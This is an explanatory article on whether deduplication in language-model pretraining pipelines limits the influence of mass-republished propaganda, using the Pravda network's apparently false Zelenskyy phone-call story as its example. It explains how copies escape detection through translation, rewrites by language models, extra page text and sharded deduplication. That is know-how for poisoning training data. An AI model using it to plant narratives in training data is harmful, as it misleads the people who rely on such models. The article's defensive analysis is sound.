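# Pretraining deduplication and the influence of mass-republished narratives on language models

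## How a republished story becomes training data

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text, most of which comes from the public web. Much of that text appears more than once, so developers remove the extra copies, a step called deduplication. They do this mainly to save computing time and to keep models from reciting passages word for word. Governments and influence networks also put the same story on many websites, so deduplication might help defend against propaganda too. Whether it does depends on how the copies differ, what the software does with them and how models learn.

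In early 2026, the website of Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment, carried a short item about a phone call between Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever. Zelenskyy had supposedly called the situation at the front catastrophic and said that Ukraine was running out of soldiers. On February 3, nine Telegram channels and twenty websites of a pro-Russian group known as the Pravda network posted the story in eleven languages, mostly French or English. The Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, documented the spread in *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). The lab found no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet with the story and no government statement about it, and concluded that the call probably never happened. Some of the Pravda pages also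 listed the Telegram accounts of Russian war correspondents as further sources, which made a single item look like several. Anyone searching for the call that week could have found about thirty posts, all based on one unsupported report.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda sites pose as news outlets but write nothing themselves. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that monitors the network, reports in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) that the sites republish posts in bulk from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites. VIGINUM, the French government's watchdog for foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. It called the operation Portal Kombat and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT firm in occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

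By October 28, 2026, CheckFirst had collected 15,046,455 articles published since June 2023 on 88 websites in 47 languages, and the network was adding around 18,000 a day. In April 2026, DFRLab put the network at more than 150 websites and more than 80 languages. The gap probably reflects different definitions of a site, since ISD's *Link by link* (2025) describes the network as largely one central domain with dozens of subdomains. None of these figures is a count of stories, and the supposed phone call alone accounts for about twenty articles.

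DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* calls it almost certain that the network publishes all this in order to reach language models. Leaked plans from a different Russian organization, the Social Design Agency, are more explicit about this aim. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg investigation, says they include a project to create about 200,000 web pages aimed at German search results and AI systems. Text can enter a training set by the same route whatever the publisher's intent, even if a state spreads it purely for its own citizens.

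### Coordination, syndication and agreement

A *coordinated narrative* is a claim or framing that one actor places in many outlets so that it seems to come from many independent sources. *Mass republication* is when the same text appears on many pages, whole, edited or translated. The phone call was both, but either can occur alone. A ministry that tells fifty editors to make the same point in their own words creates a coordinated narrative with no republished text. When three hundred newspapers print one news agency's report of an earthquake, the report is mass-republished without anyone disguising its source.

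The earthquake report is ordinary syndication. The newspapers pay the agency and normally credit it, so a reader can tell that three hundred articles rest on one reporter's work. Press releases work in much the same way, except that the sender pays, and they are harder to distinguish from coordinated narratives. DFRLab describes a press release from CGTN, China's state broadcaster, that promoted its documentary on the Iraq War while the American president was attending the 2023 Summit for Democracy. CGTN identified itself openly and used a routine commercial method, but a government was still putting one message on many pages. Such a release becomes a coordinated narrative when a reader of any given copy can no longer tell who wrote it.

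If the call had taken place, Belgian and Ukrainian newsrooms would have asked both governments about it and written independent accounts. Those accounts would make the same claim in mostly different words, and their agreement would be evidence because each newsroom could have found that the story was false. The twenty Pravda pages, by contrast, add no evidence to the first item.

Deduplication software makes none of these distinctions. It usually compares wording, so it treats the earthquake report and the Pravda item alike, and it keeps both the fifty editors' paraphrases and the honest independent accounts. How much state messaging it can catch therefore depends on how much of that messaging spreads as copied text. Much of it does, according to Princeton sociologist Brandon Stewart, who describes "the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages" in Princeton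 SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). As a result, he says, it blends in with everything else people read. The Princeton page summarizes a study that Stewart worked on, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term "institutional influence" for the power states gain over models by shaping their training text.

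### From web page to model

AI companies rarely disclose how they prepare their data, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step behind a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The models' web data end in December 2024, before the phone call, but a page telling a similar story would take the following route.

**Crawling.** A page must first get into an archive. The main public one belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, and holds over 300 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*. It grows through periodic snapshots, the latest of which contains 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). A site's design strongly affects how much of it is archived. DFRLab notes that the Pravda sites offer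 crawlers a sitemap, a directory of their articles, which makes mass collection easy. Many sites of Glassbridge, a cluster of Chinese PR firms that spread state media under other names, load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive holds those pages without the article text. Even Pravda's articles are only partly archived. By November 2025 the archive held roughly 40,000 of its English-language pages, while CheckFirst counts 2.4 million articles on the English hub as of October 2026. The two dates are almost a year apart, but most copies evidently never reached deduplication.

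Text extraction software removes the page's code and layout and keeps the running text. It usually also removes the masthead, where a human reader would see whose site it is.

**Filtering.** Ettinger and colleagues drop pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, then pages that are too short, too long, full of symbols or internally repetitive. They also drop everything not in English. For an English-only model, that rule removes ten of the eleven language versions of the phone call story before deduplication. A multilingual dataset would keep them. None of these filters checks whether a claim is true.

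The next step, deduplication, has three passes. The first, exact deduplication, removes documents that are identical character for character. The second, fuzzy deduplication, removes documents whose wording overlaps above a set threshold, such as one article on several domains with different headers. The third cuts long repeated passages out of documents that are otherwise distinct. The fuzzy pass groups near-identical documents into a *duplicate cluster* and keeps the one with the latest crawl date, so the document it keeps may as easily be a Pravda page as the item that Pravda copied.

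The document counts that Ettinger and colleagues give for their web data show how much each step takes away:

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Collected from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering | 38.8 billion |
| After exact deduplication | 12.8 billion |
| After fuzzy deduplication | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Distinct documents in the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

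Developers deduplicate because web data is full of repetition, much of which does not come from republishing. Common Crawl returns to the same addresses. Of the 2.20 billion pages in the November 2026 snapshot, only 767.9 million came from addresses it had never visited before. A developer who joins 104 snapshots may hold dozens of captures of one unchanged page. Some articles also appear on several sites, and some menus and legal notices appear on millions. Without deduplication, much of a model's training would go to text it had already processed. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that deduplication lets a model learn more from each token (a word or piece of a word), and that repeating a document more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing returns. The other common motive is to limit memorization, the tendency of models to reproduce wording from their training data.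 Ettinger and colleagues do not list propaganda among the reasons for deduplication.

**Mixing.** Developers then decide how much of each kind of text to use. Ettinger and colleagues sort the surviving web pages into 24 topics and divide each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. The score comes from a classifier that learned to favour text resembling explanatory answers and chatbot conversations over ordinary web pages, so pages score well for their style of writing. They discard the low tiers and include the very best pages up to seven times. This deliberately reintroduces repetition, but in this recipe the amount depends on a page's quality score, not on how many copies of it were on the web.

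**Pretraining and post-training.** In pretraining, the model works through the mix, here about 5.9 trillion tokens, predicting each next token and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, to reduce its errors. A shorter stage follows on 100 billion selected tokens. More than a fifth of these also come from high-scoring web pages, so the model trains on some pages again. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for correct ones. It can change what the model will assert, but the web text has already shaped the weights by then.

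Articles from state-controlled outlets get at least as far as public training sets. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million of them from FineWeb and FineWeb-2. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, built both sets from Common Crawl.

### Fetching a page while answering

A chatbot can repeat the phone call without having trained on any page about it, because many chatbots search the web when a question comes in, fetch a few pages and write their answer from those. This process, called *retrieval*, can bring a story into an answer within days of publication, long before any model trains on it. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), identifies the main danger as "data voids", topics that mainstream outlets have covered little or not at all, so that a search returns whichever sites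 do cover them. A call that only Radio Prima and the Pravda sites reported fits that description. Links from other sites make the problem worse. ISD, a London-based institute that studies extremism and disinformation, points out that search engines treat a link to a Pravda article as a sign of relevance even when the linking page refutes the article.

Deduplication works on the training set, so it has no effect on pages that a chatbot fetches while answering. The chatbot's operator can instead block a domain at that point, as DFRLab notes. Because a Pravda story may come from a fetched page, an answer that repeats it is not by itself evidence that the model learned the story in training.

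### The argument in four premises

The case for deduplication as a defence against mass-republished narratives runs like this:

1. Deduplication recognizes the copies as duplicates.
2. Developers remove the recognized copies, and the number of copies does not return later as a weight.
3. The number of copies is what moves the model.
4. What remains after the removal moves the model little.

If all four conditions hold, publishing a story on a thousand sites gives it almost no more influence on training than publishing it on one, and a single copy is also harmless.

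Suppose that *n* pages in the crawl carry a story, that deduplication leaves *k* of them, and that training runs through each remaining page *w* times on average. The model then trains on the story *k* × *w* times. The first two premises concern the data and require that *k* be far smaller than *n* and that *w* not grow with *n*. The other two concern the model and require that its answers shift noticeably after *n* exposures and hardly at all after *k* × *w*.

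For the phone call, *n* is about twenty, counting the Pravda pages. Suppose those pages covered all eleven languages, and the software caught every same-language copy but missed every translation. A multilingual training set would then keep eleven of the twenty copies, and an English-only set would keep one. The second premise could fail even with perfect detection, if a developer treated a high number of copies as a sign of quality and repeated the remaining copy to match that number. The third would fail if a claim's influence on the model depended on something other than the number of copies, such as the variety of wordings in which the claim appears or the absence of any text that contradicts it.

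The third and fourth premises can also both hold only if the effect of repetition stays small over the first few exposures and climbs later. If most of the effect came with the first handful, cutting a thousand copies to ten would change very little, even though the number of copies did matter. The fourth premise is hardest to defend for a story that few other pages cover. If a single page about the phone call survived every step, the training data might hold little else on the subject besides DFRLab's debunking.

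## Exact, near and semantic duplicates and how they are detected

The first premise is that deduplication recognizes copies of a story. Whether it does depends on what the software compares: whole documents, passages, overlap in wording, or estimated meaning. Developers usually combine several of these. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, first removes identical documents, then uses a test that takes little compute to find likely pairs by their overlapping wording, and finally checks those pairs by edit distance, roughly the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other.

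### Identical documents

Hashing is the method that requires the least computation. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, and the same text always produces the same number. The software computes this number for every document and keeps one document per number. It can process billions of pages because it never compares two texts directly. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, the hashing pass removed far more documents than the other two.

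Document hashing misses copies with even small differences, because texts that differ by one character produce unrelated hashes. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a collection of news sentences. Two entries carry the same report about New York officials, but their hashes don't match because one opens with the dateline "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)". Document hashing therefore catches a republished story only when the sites run it unchanged and text extraction has removed everything that differs between the sites.

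### Repeated passages

Lee and colleagues also brought passage-level removal to language-model data. They reasoned that people rarely put an idea in exactly the same words by chance, so when two documents share a long run of text, it is nearly always because one copied the other or both quote a third.

To find such runs, they join the whole dataset into one long sequence and build a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the sequence, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For example, the word "banana" has six suffixes, which sort as "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The two that begin with "ana" are next to each other, so the software can find the repeat by comparing only neighbours. In a dataset of billions of words, sorting likewise brings together copies of a passage from documents that were far apart.

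When two documents share a passage of at least 50 tokens, the software deletes it from one of them and keeps the rest of that document. Shared runs of under 10 tokens are very common, but Lee and colleagues found no false matches when they manually checked 25-token matches, and they doubled that length to be careful. Even with this cautious minimum, 19.4% of the tokens in RealNews, a collection of news articles from Common Crawl, belonged to repeated passages. In C4, a general web collection, the figure was 7.2%, although C4's makers had already removed repeated three-sentence spans. One 61-word piece of filler about wedding designs still appeared in C4 61,036 times.

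This method finds a story inside a longer page regardless of the surrounding text. It misses a copy with edits so closely spaced that no unchanged run reaches 50 tokens. Credits and attributions are often among the repeated text, so the software may also delete the line that names a source and leave the claim itself. Lee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not measure it. With state media, that line would be the most useful part to a reader or a later filter.

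### Overlapping wording

Fuzzy deduplication first cuts each document into *shingles*, overlapping runs of a fixed number of words or characters. With five-word shingles, the phrase "the front is close to collapse tonight" gives three: "the front is close to", "front is close to collapse" and "is close to collapse tonight". The software then treats the document as a set of shingles and ignores their order. The *Jaccard similarity* of two documents A and B is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

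J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical documents score 1, and documents with no shingle in common score 0.

Computing Jaccard similarity for every pair among billions of documents is infeasible. The usual shortcut is MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing, which toolkits such as NeMo-Curator and DataTrove include. Newer proposals mostly speed up the search without changing the definition of a duplicate. For example, *FOLD* (2026) replaces the search structure but still looks for pairs with high shingle-based Jaccard similarity.

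MinHash applies a hash function to every shingle in each of two documents and keeps the smallest value from each document. Every distinct shingle across the two documents is equally likely to produce the overall smallest value. The two minima match exactly when the shingle that produces it occurs in both documents, which happens with probability J. A single match is weak evidence of similarity, so the software repeats the procedure with, say, 112 hash functions and stores each document's 112 minima as its signature. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates J.

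Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids comparing every signature with every other. It splits each signature into *b* bands of *r* values, and two documents become candidates if at least one band matches completely. For documents with Jaccard similarity *s*, a single value agrees with probability *s* and a whole band with probability *s*^*r*. All *b* bands fail to match with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*, so the chance that the pair becomes a candidate is

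P = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) combines existing web collections in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi and uses MinHash with 14 bands of 8 hashes to find near duplicates. With that setting, two documents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 have a 92% chance of becoming a candidate pair, compared with 56% at 0.7 and 5% at 0.5. The software then estimates each candidate pair's similarity from the full signatures, rejects pairs below 0.8, joins linked documents into clusters and keeps one document per cluster.

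A developer who reports "a threshold of 0.8" has still not said much about which pairs the pipeline finds. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) also aims at 0.8, with 20 bands of 13 hashes, and Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20. The formula gives these chances of becoming a candidate:

| Jaccard similarity of the pair | 14 bands of 8 (Alrashed and Orabona) | 20 bands of 13 (*Nemotron-CC-Math*) | 450 bands of 20 (Lee and colleagues) |
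|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 68% | 99.5% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 18% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

One of these three filters lets through about a third of pairs exactly at the nominal threshold, while another lets through almost none. All three let through nearly every pair with a similarity of 0.5 or below.

The choice of shingle also affects which documents count as duplicates, so *PUFFER* (2026) treats the shingle definition as part of the duplicate rule. Alrashed and Orabona use runs of five characters, *Nemotron-CC-Math* uses runs of 24 characters, and Lee and colleagues use runs of five words. Two unrelated English articles share many five-character runs, such as those in "of the", but hardly any five-word runs. A Jaccard similarity of 0.8 therefore indicates different amounts of copying in different pipelines.

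### The same story on two longer pages

Suppose a story consists of 500 shingles and two websites publish it word for word. Each page also has 300 shingles of its own, perhaps an introduction, links to other articles and a comment thread. The pages share 500 shingles out of 500 + 300 + 300 = 1,100, so their Jaccard similarity is about 0.45. With 14 bands of 8 hashes, they have a 2.5% chance of becoming candidates.

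Having more copies of the story barely improves detection. Twenty such pages form 190 pairs, of which about five would become candidate duplicates, and the check for a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 would then reject all five. Every copy of the story stays in the dataset because Jaccard similarity compares whole pages, and these pages are rather different outside the story.

Whether the pair is detected depends largely on what the extra 300 shingles are. If they are menus, cookie notices and links, clean text extraction removes most of them. If 100 remain on each page, the similarity rises to 500/700, or 0.71, and the chance of becoming a candidate rises to 63%. If 50 remain, the similarity is 0.83 and the chance is 98%. To reach a similarity of 0.8, extraction has to leave no more than about 62 shingles of each page's own text, an eighth of the length of the story. If the 300 shingles are an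 editor's introduction, good extraction keeps them, and the similarity stays at 0.45.

Passage-level removal works in both situations. The story is one unbroken run of about 500 words, far above the 50-token minimum, so the software can cut it from every page but one and keep the rest of each page. Two pipelines with identical fuzzy settings could therefore keep one copy of this story or twenty, depending on whether they also remove repeated passages.

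Leftover page text also causes the opposite error. Two unrelated news items of 60 shingles each, on pages that share a 300-shingle template, have a similarity of 300/420, again 0.71. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran into this problem in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* when they searched 200,000 English news articles for near-copies across outlets. Of 150 detected pairs that they labelled, 27 were not copies, and all 27 matched because of shared boilerplate such as login pages and paywall notices. Deleting every line that occurred in at least 20 articles raised the share of true matches from 82% to 97%, but also lost 7 true matches. An AI assistant drafted these labels, and two of the researchers checked a subset without seeing the drafts.

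The Pravda network's sites share a template, which may help deduplication. Any menu text left in the extracted pages would make same-language copies of an article more similar. Copies of a story on unrelated local news sites would lack this shared text.

Another possible measure is *containment*, the share of one text's shingles that appear in another. The 500-shingle story has a containment of 100% in both pages, however much other text they contain. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using containment to find test questions buried in long training documents, because the text around a question does not lower the score. A document is removed if it contains at least 30% of a question's distinct 13-token sequences. But this method starts from a list of questions, so using it to find a narrative would require somebody to supply the story first.

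### Similar meaning

Semantic deduplication looks for documents with similar meaning, even when their wording differs. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. *Cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

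In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) turned this into a method for web-scale data. For text, they ran each document through a small language model and used its internal state at the last token as the embedding. They sorted the embeddings into 11,000 clusters and compared documents only within a cluster, which keeps the number of comparisons manageable but misses duplicates that fall in different clusters. They counted pairs above a chosen cosine similarity as semantic duplicates, and from each group of duplicates they kept only the document furthest from the centre of its cluster.

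On C4, a small model trained on 80% of the documents, chosen this way, did as well as one trained on the 96% that remained after MinHash deduplication. With a strict threshold, the method removed mostly templated texts in which only a place or a name changed. With a looser one, it also removed different advertisements for Nike shoes. There was no obvious point between the two at which "the same text" ended and "the same topic" began, and Abbas and colleagues did not look for one. They adjusted the threshold on a tenth of the clusters until the dataset had the size they wanted. This is a sensible way to save compute, but it means that two versions of a state-media story may or may not count as duplicates, depending on how much data the developer wants to discard.

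The method is now part of ordinary tooling. NVIDIA describes a SemDeDup-based procedure in the documentation of its data-curation software, and the pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) runs semantic deduplication after a pass for overlapping wording. *CuraWeb*'s main concern is removing too much. It argues that a fixed cosine cut-off such as 0.95 deletes useful documents near the boundary, and replaces it with a weighted vote for pairs between 0.90 and 1.00.

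Embeddings of meaning are also not automatically good at finding copies, but training can make them much better at it than word overlap. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022), Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues had people identify every reprinted story on the front pages of American newspapers for four days between 1930 and 1974. They then scored how well several methods' groupings matched the human ones, with 100 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. MinHash, which measures word overlap, scored 73.7, and an off-the-shelf model for semantic similarity scored 70. The same kind of model scored 91.5 after training on pairs of real copies.

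### Five hard cases

| What happens to the story | Document hash | Suffix array | MinHash at 0.8 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gets a new headline | misses | catches | catches | usually catch |
| A longer article quotes it | misses | catches long verbatim quotes | usually misses | usually miss |
| Software translates it | misses | misses | misses | may catch, if the model covers both languages |
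| A language model rewrites it | misses | misses, apart from long quotations | misses | catch some, along with independent reports |
| It is a reader comment repeated under unrelated articles | misses | catches if it has 50 tokens or more | misses | usually miss |

The first premise holds fairly well for complete copies in the same language, but fails for translations and rewrites. In other cases, whether it holds depends on text extraction and on whether the developer deduplicates individual passages.

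New headlines barely reduce the similarity between two copies of an article. If the copies share 500 shingles and each gets its own ten-word headline, each gains about ten shingles, and the similarity is still 500/520, or 0.96. Cuts reduce it more. Metales and colleagues imitated the way newspapers edit agency reports by removing the dateline and credit, dropping the first line and cutting the last 30%. Their detector still linked 92% of 200 such reprints to the originals, but it compared only the first 2,000 characters of each article and required a similarity of just 0.6. Over the full length, an article without its last 30% cannot score much above 0.7 against the original, so a pipeline that requires 0.8 would keep most of these reprints, although a suffix array would still find the shared text.

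**A quotation inside a longer article** lowers the similarity score in the same way as the extra text in the 500-shingle example, but by more. If a 2,500-shingle article quotes the whole 500-shingle story, its similarity to the story is 0.2. Whole-document embeddings have the same problem. *RETSim* (2023) introduces a neural model for matching texts. Its whole-document version did worse than MinHash once one text was more than about 1.5 times as long as the other, while a version for partial matches beat MinHash at every length ratio. Passage-level removal handles quotations best, but it removes them regardless of why an article quotes the story, so it may cut the quotation out of a fact-check and leave the propaganda page intact.

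A translation shares almost no wording with the original except names and numbers, so no method based on wording can link them. Deduplication software often doesn't compare documents across languages. Alrashed and Orabona, for example, deduplicate each language separately. The phone call story could therefore remain in the training data in all eleven of its languages.

Two translations of one text into the *same* language are easier to detect. Silcock and colleagues applied their trained model to 90,671 patents in C4, many of them machine-translated into English. The model placed 7,431 of the patents in duplicate groups, while MinHash placed 733. In a manual check of 50 groups that only the model had found, 4% were judged false.

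Translations that deduplication keeps may still act like copies during training. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) measured the direction in which each of 1,000 English texts would push a model's weights, and did the same for their Chinese, French and German versions. In weaker models, the directions for a text and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, they became increasingly similar. The study measured single updates and did not test the models' later output, so it does not show that repeated translations affect that output as much as repeated copies would. It does suggest that the number of duplicates depends partly on the model, and that a count based on wording will be too low for a more capable one.

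**Rewrites by language models** escaped wording-based detection completely in the one large test so far. Metales and colleagues had three models retell the same 200 articles as a different newspaper might, keeping every fact and name. Their detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to the originals. The median similarity was between 0.04 and 0.06, so no realistic change to the threshold would have helped.

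Embedding models did better, detecting between 46% and 75% of the rewrites when Metales and colleagues set each model's threshold to wrongly flag 5% of a set of comparison articles. But independent reports of the same event were almost as similar to the original as the rewrites were. Their median cosine similarity was 0.84 to 0.94, depending on the model, compared with 0.89 to 0.98 for the rewrites. A developer who lowers the threshold far enough to remove most rewrites will also remove independent reports, even though agreement among them is real evidence.

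A simpler signal, the share of an article's names, dates and figures that are new, separated rewrites from independent reports better. A rewrite mostly keeps these details from the original, while a reporter who covers the event independently usually adds others. With this test, Metales and colleagues caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it found only 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source such as a press release. It also cannot distinguish a report that a minister confirmed something from one that the minister denied it, so it might merge a false story with its refutation. Embeddings may well have the same weakness, since a denial repeats most of the original claim.

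**A repeated reader comment** is much shorter than the articles above it. A 60-word comment has 56 five-word shingles. If it appears under two unrelated articles of 800 shingles each, the two pages have a similarity of about 0.03, and each page's embedding will mostly reflect its article. The suffix array finds the comment if it is at least 50 tokens long (roughly 40 words) and misses shorter ones. Much of this may not matter in practice, because text extraction often discards comment sections before deduplication. Where extraction keeps them, a short comment can appear in the training data as many times as people posted it.

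### Why developers do not simply lower the threshold

Real copies can have a Jaccard similarity well below 0.8. Among the reprinted newspaper stories that Silcock and colleagues labelled, the average was 0.23 with five-word shingles and 0.30 with three-word ones. Nearly a third of the pairs shared no run of 15 words, so a 50-token rule would also have missed them. These figures overstate the problem for web text because the stories came from scanned pages, where a scanning error in one word changes all five of the five-word shingles that contain it.

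Silcock and colleagues also tested web articles. In the news portion of C4, about 13 million articles, their trained model placed 902,019 in duplicate groups, while MinHash with ten-word shingles and a threshold of 0.8 found 81,994. In a sample of the groups only the model found, 20% were false, often because one article was an updated version of the other. C4's makers had already removed many of the easiest copies, which makes MinHash look worse than it would on raw web data. Even so, a gap this large means standard fuzzy deduplication misses a great many reworked news stories.

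Researchers who trace text reuse use a much lower similarity threshold. Waight and colleagues searched a Chinese-language web dataset for state media and counted a page as a match if its cosine similarity was at least 0.2, according to their project page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* Their vectors record which five-word sequences (shingles) a document contains, so this cosine measures wording, unlike the cosine between embeddings. If two documents have *n* distinct shingles each and share *c* of them, their cosine is *c*/*n* and their Jaccard similarity is *c*/(2*n* − *c*). A cosine of 0.2 then corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11, and the usual deduplication threshold of 0.8 Jaccard similarity corresponds to a cosine of 0.89.

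| Pair of documents | Jaccard | Cosine of shingle sets | Match at Jaccard 0.8? | Match at cosine 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500-shingle story with a new ten-word headline | 0.96 | 0.98 | yes | yes |
| Same story on two pages with 300 other shingles each | 0.45 | 0.63 | no | yes |
| Average reprint in the scanned newspapers | 0.23 | about 0.37 | no | yes |
| Typical rewrite by a language model | 0.04–0.06 | about 0.08–0.11 | no | no |

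One threshold is for counting matches and the other is for deleting them. Someone counting matches can inspect the doubtful ones and report an error rate, but a developer who deletes them loses the text. At web scale, even a small error rate means losing millions of documents that were not copies.

Silcock and colleagues ran MinHash with a loose setting on 10 million newspaper articles. They used 15 bands of only 2 hashes, which gives a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.3 a 76% chance of becoming a candidate. With this setting, the average reprinted story seemed to have appeared 11.6 times, compared with 6.3 in the hand-labelled data, so MinHash had probably grouped unrelated articles together. It also found fewer distinct reprinted stories than the trained model, about 486,000 compared with 810,000.

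Even when two articles have little text in common, the amount of overlap can help identify whether they share a source, though with some errors. Metales and colleagues collected 63 pairs of articles that drew on the same source and 100 pairs of independent reports, all with a Jaccard similarity below 0.2. Plain Jaccard similarity ranked a random same-source pair above a random independent pair 90% of the time, because some of the reworked articles kept long passages of the original. The neural similarity models did so between 61% and 76% of the time.

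## Which copies survive deduplication in real corpora

Developers often divide a large dataset into parts and compare documents only within each part, so one copy of a story can survive in every part that contains it. How they divide the data can affect the number of surviving copies as much as the similarity threshold does.

### How much of the data the software compares

A small corpus can be deduplicated in a single run. For *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, one MinHash run with a threshold of 0.8 covered all 298,102 documents and removed 418. A later check of 2,944 sampled documents still found 180 (about 6%) with at least half of their content elsewhere in the training set. A single run over the whole corpus misses copies whose similarity falls below the threshold.

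Hugging Face built FineWeb by deduplicating each Common Crawl snapshot separately. It had first removed duplicates across all snapshots, but models trained on the result did little better than models trained without that step. In one of the oldest snapshots, only about a tenth of the text remained after this step, and it made worse training data than the nine tenths removed. Good pages probably stay online for years and recur in later snapshots, so removing them from an old snapshot leaves mostly pages that soon disappeared. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change, from deduplicating the previous version of the dataset as a whole to deduplicating the new one crawl by crawl.

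When each snapshot is deduplicated separately, a story keeps more copies if it appears in more snapshots. The twenty Pravda pages about the phone call appeared on the same day, so Common Crawl would probably capture most of them in one or two snapshots, and each snapshot would keep about one copy per language. An article that stays online for five years can appear in dozens of snapshots and survive once in each. Deduplication by snapshot therefore removes a larger share of the copies from a sudden burst than from a permanent archive, such as a state broadcaster's website.

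Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *CulturaX*, combined older web collections in 167 languages and deduplicated each language separately. This can remove repeated copies in the same language, whatever their date, but it does not compare a story with its translation. They did not deduplicate languages with 100,000 documents or fewer, because they wanted to keep as much text in them as possible. Every copy in those languages that passes the other filters therefore stays in the dataset.

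### What happens when copies land in different shards

Developers often divide the data further because deduplication takes a lot of computing power and memory. Deduplicating *The Nordic Pile* (2023), a collection of text in Nordic languages, required memory roughly three times the size of the dataset. The team therefore split most languages into *shards*, parts small enough to process, and compared documents within a shard or between pairs of shards.

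Ettinger and colleagues could remove exact duplicates across all of Olmo 3's web data, since hashes take up little space. For near-duplicates, they divided the remaining pages into 32 shards of about equal size and ran MinHash within each. Near-identical pages in different shards were never compared, so this step kept both.

Suppose 100 near-identical pages fall into the 32 shards at random. The chance that a given shard receives none of them is (31/32)^100, or about 4%. On average, 30.7 shards contain at least one of the pages, so about 31 copies remain even if the software catches every duplicate within a shard. In general, *n* copies spread at random over *S* shards leave an average of

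*k* = *S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*n*)

| Near-identical copies before | Left with one shard | Left with 16 shards | Left with 32 shards | Left with 100 shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 11.6 | 15.0 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 16.0 | 30.7 | 63.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 100.0 |

When each shard is deduplicated separately, at most one copy per shard survives, so with 32 shards a thousand copies leave hardly more survivors than a hundred copies do. A campaign with a thousand near-identical pages loses 97% of them, while one with twenty loses only a quarter. If a handful of exposures is enough to influence a model, sharded deduplication offers almost no protection.

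The example is only approximate for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues do not say how they assigned pages to shards. If they grouped pages by crawl date, copies from the same week would have ended up in the same shard, and fewer would remain. The calculation also applies only to near-duplicates, such as one story under different headers, because the earlier pass removes identical pages from the whole dataset.

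Olmo 3's last pass deletes repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (around 80 English words). It also works shard by shard, with 56 or 57 shards. If the pages are again distributed at random and each shard keeps one occurrence of a passage, about 24 of the 31 copies remain.

In practice, deduplicating a dataset in separate shards leaves many duplicates behind. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways of building training data, ran MinHash across the whole of several finished datasets. One was its own imitation of RefinedWeb, an English web dataset, which had already gone through MinHash and suffix-array deduplication in 16 shards. The new run would have removed another 45% of its 2 billion documents. It would have removed almost nothing from the official RefinedWeb, which was apparently deduplicated in one piece.

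For DCLM-Baseline, which the project had deduplicated in 100 shards, the figure was 85%. Sharding does not account for all of that, because the project used a Bloom filter, whose criterion for a duplicate differs from MinHash's.

*CCNet* (2019) removes repeated paragraphs by comparing their hashes, and it measured how the number of shards compared affects how much text remains. Comparing one shard of a 2019 snapshot only with itself left 42% of the characters, while comparing the same shard with 100 shards left 28%. The developers settled on blocks of 50 shards, about 3% of the snapshot, to save memory.

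### Which copy the software keeps

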